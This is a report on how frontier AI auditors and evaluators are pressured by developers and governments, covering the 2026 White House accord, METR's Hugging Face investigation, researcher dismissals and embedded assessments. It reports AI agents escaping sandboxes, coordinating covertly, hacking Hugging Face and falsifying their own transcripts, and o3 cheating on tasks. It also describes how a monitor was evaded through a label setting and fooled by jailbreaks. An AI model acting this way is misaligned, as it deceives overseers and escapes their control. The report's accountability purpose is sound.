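# Protecting Frontier AI Auditors and Evaluators from Coercion, Capture and Pressure

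## Who checks frontier AI companies and how they can be influenced

In frontier AI evaluation, outsiders examine the most capable AI systems and the companies that build them. These companies, known as developers, test their own models, but regulators, customers and the public have little means of checking what developers report. Outside evaluators can provide that check only if they are free to report what they find, and their position is often weak. A developer usually decides which version of a model an outsider may test, for how long, and how much of the result may be published. Governments can cut a testing body's budget or replace its head. Criminals, rivals and foreign states can threaten evaluators or spy on them.

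An evaluator, in the broad sense, is any person or organisation outside the developer that tests an AI system or examines the developer's safety practices. Auditors are evaluators who check a company's claims or practices against a stated standard and issue a conclusion on which others rely. Red-teamers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Politicians and companies often use "auditor" loosely, which matters because an auditor without a stated standard has to argue with the company under audit about what counts as a failure.

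### The checkers

The Californian nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is among the best-known outside evaluators. It measures what AI agents can do on a computer, from small code edits to fully autonomous AI research, and more recently it has studied whether agents might take actions that no human intended. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Donations pay for nearly all of this work. METR has taken no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers, but the companies give it access to their models and a significant amount of free usage.

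Apollo Research, based in London, tests AI models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals their developers did not intend. Transluce, a nonprofit in San Francisco, builds open tools for inspecting how models behave. Commercial firms from related fields are also entering the market. One is Schellman, a cybersecurity assessor that also sells AI assurance. Its chief executive, Desai (2026), raised the question of who audits the AI auditors in *Schellman CEO*. Developers also contract red-teamers directly. OpenAI, for instance, has kept a network of paid outside experts since 2023, often under confidentiality agreements. These red-teamers may see a model before anyone else outside the company and have the least freedom to talk about it.

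Governments run their own testing bodies. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which Britain's AI Security Institute published before taking its present name in February 2025, describes pre-release tests that the institute ran in cooperation with companies. Its American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department, was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI. The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026) covered the agreements, announced in May, that let the US government evaluate new models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their public release. Like the British tests, these evaluations depend on the companies' consent.

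Regulators have legal powers that testers lack. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and the Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself and impose fines. The office pays METR for technical help in assessing the risk that humans lose control of AI systems. METR also receives money from the UK institute and works with it as a partner. Few people are able to do this work, and judging the independence of any one of these bodies requires looking at its ties to the others.

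### Capture, coercion and pressure

Coercion is the use of threats or punishment to change or suppress a finding. Capture is a gradual shift in a checker's judgement towards the interests of the companies it checks, with or without bad intent. Pressure covers every other influence on a finding, such as a short deadline, limited access or the prospect of losing future work.

A developer that threatens to sue unless an evaluator deletes a paragraph is using coercion, and the evaluator knows it has happened and can complain. If the developer allows four days of testing when the evaluator asked for four weeks, that is pressure, but it may have an innocent explanation, since developers have genuine release dates, trade secrets and reasons to keep dangerous details out of print. An evaluator who no longer thinks of asking for four weeks after several years of friendly engagements has experienced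 something closer to capture. Capture is the hardest of the three to detect because a captured evaluator sincerely believes the report, and rules against threats do not address it.

Accountants distinguish independence in fact from independence in appearance. The first means being free of influence, and the second means that a reasonable outsider who knew the circumstances would see the checker as free of it. The AI Security Institute referred to both when it listed the removal of "real or perceived conflicts or biases" as a benefit of outside evaluation. An evaluator may reach honest conclusions and still fail to persuade anyone if it does not appear independent, and critics can exploit this. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported attacks on some outside evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long-standing concern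 about AI risk. Whether or not such ties affect test results, a developer or politician can cite them to dismiss unfavorable ones.

### Who holds which lever

The examples below are hypothetical. Each shows one way in which a lever could change what an evaluator finds or publishes.

| Who holds it | Lever | How it could change a finding |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Money | An evaluator who needs next year's contract describes a serious flaw as a minor one. |
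| Developers | Access | The developer withholds the version of the model without safety filters, so the evaluator never sees what it can do. |
| Developers | Publication rights | The developer invokes a redaction right, a contractual power to have material removed from a report, and strikes out the one failed test. |
| Developers | Future jobs | A tester who hopes to join the company softens a critical conclusion. |
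| Developers | Lawsuits | A researcher drops a finding after a lawyer's letter alleges a breach of the terms of use. |
| Governments | Budgets | A testing institute loses staff and stops examining the risk that troubled a favoured company. |
| Governments | Appointments | A new director decides that an awkward class of risk lies outside the institute's remit. |
| Governments | Dismissal | A minister removes the head of a testing team a week before an unwelcome report is due. |
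| Outsiders | Threats | Anonymous messages about an evaluator's family persuade the evaluator to withdraw from a project. |
| Outsiders | Surveillance | A foreign service reads an evaluator's messages and identifies a confidential source, after which other sources stop talking. |
| Outsiders | Hacking | An intruder alters test logs, and the evaluator certifies a result that never occurred. |

Several of these sources of influence can affect evaluators even if no developer deliberately uses them. METR has given up developers' money, which removes one source of influence, but its work still depends on access and free usage that developers can withdraw. A developer can also put pressure on its own staff, who are often an evaluator's best source of information. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 has made this a current concern.

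Time is an easily overlooked part of access. The AI Security Institute sorted its tests into tiers. Automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including quality checks and reporting. Tests with manual effort and some expert red-teaming take another one to two weeks. The deepest assessments, with full expert red-teaming and sometimes studies of how much a model helps human users do harm, can take several weeks. The institute warned that the quickest tier gives low confidence that the tests have reached a model's most advanced capabilities. A developer that offers only one week therefore limits the conclusions the report can support, even if it never comments on the report's content.

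Government evaluators can be influenced in a similar way through their budgets. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) assesses a proposed framework in which CAISI would have to evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore be effective only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to finish evaluations on time. Whoever set the centre's budget could weaken the check without interfering with any report.

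Government testers also face more direct political influence. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is an independent division of the Commerce Department. Such a reporting line does not prove that anyone altered a result, but it makes the centre look less independent and gives a developer on good terms with the White House a second way to influence the tester. Some developers have spent money on good relations with the White House. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman gave a combined US$25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with President Trump. The donation does not show interference with testing either, but it would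 be a mistake to assume that developers cannot influence how governments use their power over testers.

### What the law requires

The law does little to guarantee outside evaluators a role. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories to its safety chapter commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is at least as safe as a comparable earlier one or an early search finds no suitable evaluator. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk and to what extent outside evaluators took part, but does not require them to use any. It also protects some employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, relies on similar published safety frameworks and also does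 not require outside evaluation.

The two American statutes make outside evaluation more visible but let the developer set its terms. In principle, a company that dislikes its evaluator can drop it and disclose that it no longer has one.

### The White House accord

The newest American commitment is a political one, the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft, one of the companies that agreed in May to government testing, is not among them. The accord followed a series of incidents in which models from several signatories reached beyond their test environments, in some cases into other organisations' systems.

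It sets out four layers of control. Companies should have internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team should check that those controls work. An independent external "auditor or evaluator" should then assess the same thing, and an independent board committee should receive reports from both and see that the company fixes the problems. The six already followed several of these practices, as Deutscher (2026) pointed out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*.

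A company that ignores the accord faces no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quoted his explanation that it would work because "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake". This gives companies an incentive to avoid accidents, but it gives little help to an auditor with an unwelcome finding about something that has not gone wrong yet, which is when a finding is most useful. Critics of the accord wanted law instead. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) quoted Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on the internet and society, who argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race would reduce the risks. NPR also reported that the accord's text says the four steps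 might eventually be worth writing into law.

The September text had no dates, but on 3 December the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, met the six companies and agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported that by 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish any work.

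The companies will hire their auditors a month before the deadline for setting their own minimum standards. An auditor may therefore have no firm standards to audit against, or may help write the rules and later judge compliance with them. Outside standards exist, such as the framework for AI safety audits that the startup AIUC released in 2025, but Deutscher noted that it drew on input from several prominent AI companies and more than 250 executives of large corporations. It is hard to write such standards without industry knowledge, but relying on it lets the audited companies help decide what counts as passing.

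The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement in which the companies "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", so the developer chooses the auditor and presumably pays it. METR could not take such a job for a fee under its current funding practice. The companies have only four weeks to find an auditor, which favours firms that already work for them or that sell general assurance. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, and press accounts of the accord mention no duty to publish the reports. As reported, the accord does not change developers' control over money, access and publication. It does let the auditor report to directors who do not run the safety programme, which has some value if those directors are willing to act.

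### Four views on protection

People who accept that evaluators need more protection disagree about where it should come from. Some think access by agreement can work if the terms are public, so that outsiders can see what a developer allowed, withheld or removed. The current test of this approach is the embedded programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic, which place evaluators inside the company. Others want a regulated auditing profession, with licences, conflict-of-interest rules and a body that can discipline auditors. A third group wants government inspectors with a legal right of entry. A fourth has less faith in any appointed checker and would protect insiders who speak up and researchers who test models without an invitation.

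Much of the disagreement is about whether an evaluator who needs the developer's permission to begin can ever report freely. Advocates of a profession and advocates of inspectors both say no, but they disagree about whether private firms or the state should do the work. The Institute for Security and Technology observed that with roughly five frontier developers to cover, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from nothing. The reports about CAISI and the White House give reason to doubt that it would be more independent. Even people within the same camp disagree about who should choose and pay the evaluator. Another question is how much any official channel can achieve if only people inside the company know the most damaging facts.

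## Documented cases of pressure on AI evaluators

The most detailed public account of the terms a developer has set for outside evaluators followed an accident at OpenAI. In July 2026 the company was running AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. The agents got around the barriers meant to isolate them, coordinated through a hidden message board and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the break-in. It then asked METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, to examine how the agents had behaved.

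### The Hugging Face investigation

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who was on contract to METR. They published their results on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had agreed at the outset to let them describe the scope and terms of the engagement, and they did so at length.

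The agreement, reached on 29 July, limited the investigators to seven questions, mostly about the agents, and excluded most questions about OpenAI's conduct. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the benchmark's design had contributed to the incident. The agreement omitted three topics from a list of questions METR had already published for investigations of this kind: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned repairs.

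OpenAI also chose the period the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July. It said it chose the first date because a model had gained administrator access that day to the internal software repository that the agents later used for their message board, and the second because it was the date of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face also reported cutting the agents off on 13 July. The end date suits a study of the attack on Hugging Face better than a study of agents out of control at OpenAI, because the agents went on compromising OpenAI's own systems after that date. The investigators could not examine that later activity, or the agents' earlier use of unauthorised message boards during training, which began in May.

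Nearly all the data the investigators received dated from 7 July or later, which explains why some accounts give a shorter period than the formal one. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, both give the scope as 7 to 13 July.

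The original plan allowed two days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, which brought the total to six.

| Visit | What OpenAI provided | What the investigators learned |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 285 agent transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion, and, late on the last day, the contents of the main message board | A first picture of the attack, with substantial doubt about how complete the data were |
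| 5–6 August | More time with the same data, explanations from staff and a higher limit on computer analysis | That the transcripts held only a minority of the activity related to the attack |
| 15–16 August | 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set, chosen by a simple search like one the investigators had proposed | That some agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts, and how the large joint projects had unfolded |

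A disagreement over whether the data was complete led to the third visit. On 3 August the investigators sent OpenAI a proposal for a wider set of data. To save time, they offered to go ahead without it if they could state clearly what was missing. OpenAI took that option and said that assembling the data would take substantial extra time. The next draft, on 7 August, reported the gap. The investigators had sampled messages from the board and tried to find the agents that wrote them, but they succeeded for only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample, concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity, and offered a fuller set. With that set, the investigators could match 99 of 100 sampled messages to an agent in their data.

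This counts against the idea that OpenAI simply obstructed the inquiry. The investigators could not compel OpenAI to hand anything over, but their bargaining power seems to have come from being able to report publicly that their evidence was incomplete, which OpenAI had reason to avoid. It is not known whether this was why OpenAI relented. METR credits the company's willingness to share and calls the exercise an excellent precedent.

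The investigators also never got to question the main model behind the attack, an internal research prototype. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and had to request each dataset. METR took no fee, but the team used about US$400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI, mostly to have GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, read transcripts that were too long and numerous for three people. Instances of Sol made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. The report warns that Sol made errors, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and could have lied without anyone noticing.

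OpenAI also had the right to redact any non-public information. The two sides tried to agree on wording to mark each cut, and the report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed various figures and some context on how the main model was trained and used, citing its intellectual property. Its comments covered more than confidential information, and after several rounds of feedback the investigators made corrections and changed the text's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone.

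METR's work depends on good relations with developers, and the investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next accident. They wrote in a footnote that "these considerations impacted judgment calls we made" in drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Evaluators rarely put this in writing. Readers still cannot tell which sentences would have been blunter without this influence. OpenAI did not need to threaten anyone, since the prospect of losing future access was enough. This is better described as pressure than capture, because the investigators noticed the influence and disclosed it.

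The dispute over the investigation is mostly about how to describe these facts. The New York Times reported on 3 September that OpenAI had dictated the terms, limited the data to a single week and restricted other access. Senator Richard Blumenthal followed up in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 9 September, asking whether OpenAI had refused METR and Redwood anything they requested and whether they had seen complete logs for the whole operation (Blumenthal, 2026). METR's account supports the central charge, since OpenAI set the dates and excluded subjects. Nearly all of the data came from a single week, although the agreed period covered 18 days. METR also describes OpenAI as "very forthcoming" in answering questions. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls the work a third-party assessment of the model behaviour seen in the incident, which is a fair description,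 but the work was not an assessment of OpenAI.

Blumenthal's letter also shows what METR and Redwood could miss because they had no mandate to look for a wider pattern. Other researchers, who had no agreement with OpenAI to respect, had since found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and had apparently been coordinating there for weeks.

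No public evidence shows that OpenAI made the investigators change a conclusion, but the company could shape the report earlier by deciding which conclusions they were able to reach.

### The dismissal of METR's contact at OpenAI

Five weeks after the report appeared, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical point of contact at the company, and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Wang managed safety programmes. The Wall Street Journal broke the news on 1 October. OpenAI said at the time that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. Early coverage, including Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026), mentioned reports that some of the material might have reached an outside AI safety organisation.

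Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied on 8 October with a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, published in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. The letter gives a different story for each of the three.

Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it fired him because of how he had communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. The letter adds that this kind of investigation had no precedent, that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the work, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood at the time.

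Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, which means keeping their written reasoning open enough for humans to spot problems in it. According to the letter, he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

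Wang's case has no evident connection to outside evaluators. She said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and that its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. Later, by her account, she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

All three deny leaking information for a 1 September article in The Information about the design of OpenAI's newest model, which the company acknowledged was harder to monitor. They also mention rumours about a shared board-level memo, and say OpenAI never raised the matter with them.

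OpenAI responded the next day that an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations. The company did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident, or say which policies the three had broken or how.

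Both sides accept that OpenAI dismissed the three and that Korbak was METR's contact. They dispute the reason, but their accounts are closer than they look. If Korbak gave METR information in a way OpenAI had not approved, the company could honestly call it mishandling sensitive information and he could honestly call it doing his job. Whether it was misconduct would then depend on what the rules said in August. OpenAI says they were clear, but according to the letter, the company was still working them out. Outsiders cannot settle this without the policies and the findings of the internal investigation. The three cases also differ, which makes a single explanation harder to accept, whether that is retaliation or a shared breach of the rules.

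Developers need to protect secrets, and working with an evaluator should not make an employee immune from dismissal for a real breach. But the effect on evaluators is the same whether or not OpenAI was right. METR's investigation shows how much an evaluator relies on insiders. The team spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, who explained how the company had put the datasets together. One researcher said the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they obeyed one another. Another helped the team check 18.8 million repository entries that were not in its own dataset. An evaluator cannot request a file without knowing it exists, and usually learns of it from someone inside the company.

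Even if a company leaves its contract with an evaluator unchanged, staff who have just seen the evaluator's main contact escorted out by a security guard may answer only the questions they are asked and copy in a lawyer. The report will be worse, and the evaluator may never find out what it missed. Confusion about the rules adds to the problem, because employees who do not know what they are allowed to share will share less than they could. One of the letter's more practical requests is therefore for OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

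The dismissals came too late to affect the Hugging Face report, but the three researchers worried about the next report. On 12 September Altman had publicly promised independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR or limit what outside evaluators could see.

### Short testing windows before release

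In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, down from months previously. A person who had tested GPT-4, released in 2023, said they had six months, and that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Some testers of o3, which OpenAI was about to release, had less than a week. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, and was satisfied with the balance between speed and thoroughness.

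METR, one of the groups that tested o3, had about three weeks to do so. It reported that month that it had tested the model in a relatively short time with simple tools, and that a more determined effort would probably have drawn better performance from it. METR still caught o3 trying to cheat on its tasks in a small share of attempts.

That result suggests that a few days of testing can be enough to show that a model has a dangerous ability or habit, but is rarely enough to show that it does not. If a behaviour appears in 1% of attempts, an evaluator with time for 100 independent attempts has about a 37% chance of never seeing it (0.99^100). With 300 attempts, the chance falls to about 5%. Abilities that appear only after skilled people have worked out how to elicit them are even harder to find quickly. A tight schedule therefore favours the developer, even if nobody intends it to, because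 the findings that evaluators miss are mostly unfavourable to the developer.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI shortened the tests to avoid particular findings, and competition to release models is enough to explain the decision. It is also unknown what the 2025 testers would have found with more time. The Hugging Face investigation provides the closest evidence, because the same people reported to OpenAI after two, four and six days. They learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified records, and eventually found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. If OpenAI had held them to the original two days, their published report would have treated those records as genuine. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI supplied more data along with the extra time.

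### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed documents from nonprofit groups that had criticised it, as part of a lawsuit to which it was a party. The groups were advocates and did not evaluate models, so this is not a case of pressure on an evaluator, but it shows that a developer can use a lawsuit to demand documents from its critics.

In October 2025, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, said publicly that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena from OpenAI. It asked for his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. The subpoena was part of Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's plan to turn itself into a more conventional company. Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation, had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to block the change. It had also been campaigning for SB 53, California's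 AI safety law. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, a small watchdog group, described a similar demand, which covered the journalists, congressional offices and former employees the group had talked to about OpenAI's restructuring. NBC News counted seven nonprofits that had received subpoenas.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, defended the subpoenas. He said that several organisations had joined the opposition to OpenAI's restructuring after Elon Musk sued, and that the company wanted to know who was funding them and whether they were coordinating with Musk. Encode and The Midas Project both said that Musk did not fund them. Encode's Nathan Calvin accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that the affair "doesn't seem great".

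Kwon's reason is plausible for Encode, which had taken a position in the case, but weaker for The Midas Project, which had not. It also does not easily explain a demand for messages about a state bill. However, American litigants often request more documents than they need, so the breadth of the requests alone does not prove an intention to intimidate.

OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics demanded records of conversations with former employees, and evaluators have reason to pay attention. An organisation such as METR holds confidential notes of what developers' staff have told it. A subpoena for those notes could expose its sources and cost a small nonprofit a great deal in legal fees, even if a judge narrowed the request. OpenAI's subpoenas changed no evaluator's findings, but they may discourage insiders from talking to outsiders.

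### What the record lacks

None of these cases involves an allegation that someone bribed or physically threatened an evaluator. Neither METR's account of its investigation nor the letter from the three dismissed researchers contains one. This is only weak evidence about the field as a whole, because both parties to a successful bribe have strong reason to keep quiet, and the victim of a threat may judge that publicity would make things worse. For now, concern about bribery and physical threats rests on what has happened in other industries and on how much money is at stake in AI.

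There is also no documented case of an evaluator reversing a conclusion because a developer demanded it. The recorded effects of pressure are narrower questions, missing data, softer wording and less time. A reversal would be hard to detect from outside because drafts are normally confidential. METR could describe its drafts and the changes between them only because OpenAI agreed to let it discuss the terms. Many red-teamers have signed agreements that forbid them from disclosing similar details.

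All four cases concern OpenAI. The company may well put more pressure on outsiders than its rivals do, but it has also attracted more press attention than most of them, and it let METR publish an account of an embarrassing accident that a more secretive developer could have kept private. A developer that never gives evaluators access would have no disputes with them to report, so the number of known incidents is a poor guide to which companies treat their evaluators worst.

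## The case for access by agreement, with the terms made public

Private evaluators have no legal right to enter a developer's offices, read its training records or question its staff. They have deep access today only where a developer has granted it. People who favour access by agreement would mostly like evaluators to be in a stronger position, but they expect to learn more from imperfect access now than from waiting for a law. They also think an evaluator without legal powers can have some leverage if it is allowed to tell readers which questions the developer ruled out, which requests the developer refused and what the developer cut from the report.

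Apollo Research, in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), calls this right "meta-transparency" and treats OpenAI's consent to it as an essential part of its current arrangement. The best evidence that it works is still the fuller dataset OpenAI supplied during the Hugging Face investigation, though that is a single case.

OpenAI's earlier contracts gave evaluators no such right. The company's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. One required testers to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. Another defined confidential information to include its own terms, so a tester who signed it could not tell readers about an approval clause. A third left researchers freer to publish noncommercial work on models OpenAI had already released. OpenAI said it reviewed drafts for confidentiality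 and accuracy, and pointed to reports by METR and Apollo that it had cleared, but readers of those reports could not know what it would have refused to clear.

### Why evaluators want to work inside

Most outside testers have accessed models through an online interface, shortly before release. Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model that works against its developer might do its worst damage inside the company, long before release. Many risks also depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. In addition, a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

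An embedded assessment, in which outside evaluators work inside the company for weeks or months, is meant to close these gaps. METR carried out the first one at Anthropic in March 2026. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research nonprofit GovAI, describes what it involved. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The system monitored only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. An agent could remove that label by changing a single software setting, and so avoid monitoring altogether. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

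The METR employee also found that the system missed the work of subagents, helpers that an agent launches to do part of a task. Anthropic fixed that bug in less than a day. Simple jailbreaks, inputs written to get around a model's safeguards, reliably fooled the AI monitors even when METR had warned them about the attack.

A test from outside would probably have missed these findings, and they support the claim that consent can produce real scrutiny. They were also easy to act on, since nobody had to delay a model or admit to having misled the public. METR mentions no formal route in its account of the pilot for escalating a problem if Anthropic had declined to fix it. The pilot is better evidence of what embedded evaluators can find than of how a developer behaves when a finding is hard to act on.

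### The promises of September 2026

After the summer's incidents, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He promised an outside team ongoing access, with desks in Anthropic's offices, company laptops and permissions like its internal risk assessment teams have. Sam Altman followed on 12 September, promising "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

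METR's March pilot at Anthropic would not have met either promise, since it assigned one person to part of one system for three weeks. But it went further than that summer's investigation at OpenAI in one respect, because METR could attack Anthropic's live monitoring directly.

Evaluators moved to define the promise before developers did. On 18 September more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter to all frontier companies. They wanted evaluators to keep full editorial control and to publish their methods, findings, access and terms. They also asked companies to embed several organisations at once and to let those organisations report where they disagreed with one another or with company staff. A developer that hosts only one evaluator can dismiss an unwelcome conclusion as that group's eccentricity, which is harder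 when a second group has reached it separately.

OpenAI published its own list four days later. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the list had four areas of work and seven principles, one of which was that the company should have time to fix problems before an evaluator publishes them. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and Goodfire as the organisations that would begin pilots.

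### From scope to escalation

An embedded assessment starts with an agreement on what to assess. Apollo's pilot has the largest staffing commitment of the four, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo had set out almost the same list on 1 October in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), as claims that any developer must be able to make with confidence. Apollo therefore seems to have written much of its own brief, which METR and Redwood did not get to do in July.

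Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower job. For six weeks starting in early December, Transluce staff will review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended). They will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw reasoning. They can also see selected tests, many records from earlier training and test runs, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace.

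METR's brief is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. According to the company's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR will set its own priorities within that run and can sample saved versions of the model, records of its behaviour and monitoring data. The July terms had excluded the effects of training, so repeated negotiation seems to have widened METR's access. METR and OpenAI have also preliminarily agreed on a separate test of OpenAI's monitors.

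Goodfire fits the role of an outside check least well. Its researchers will analyse the internal workings of models to help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Their main audience is OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of its findings. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work. He also cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal may show that Goodfire values its independence, but an outsider could reasonably hesitate to rely on an evaluator that its host has tried to buy.

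The developer also approves the auditor's staff. OpenAI must review each member of Transluce's embedded team and can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company has good reason to check people who will see its secrets, and even under international nuclear safeguards, individual inspectors need the state's consent, as Charnock and colleagues point out. But the same power would let a company turn away someone it found difficult. For instance, a researcher who had left OpenAI after a dispute over safety might know where to look but also have an arguable conflict of interest. Transluce has promised to report refused requests for access but has made no specific promise to report rejected staff.

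After they start work, evaluators discover they need access that nobody thought to include. Transluce can ask for more access at any point, and OpenAI decides whether to give it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. This is the clearest example of the disclosure that supporters of access by agreement rely on.

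OpenAI also closely controls evaluators' conversations with employees, from whom evaluators often learn what to ask for. Apollo's team may talk to employees whom the company has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, the evaluators must bring OpenAI in before the conversation becomes substantive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI provides an attestation, a formal statement confirming it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

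A fair argument for attestation is that employees can be wrong, know only part of a story or speak carelessly, and a company should not have to answer for every remark as though it were an official position. A formal confirmation also gives readers firmer evidence than an anonymous quotation. The drawback is that OpenAI decides whether readers see some of the evidence against it.

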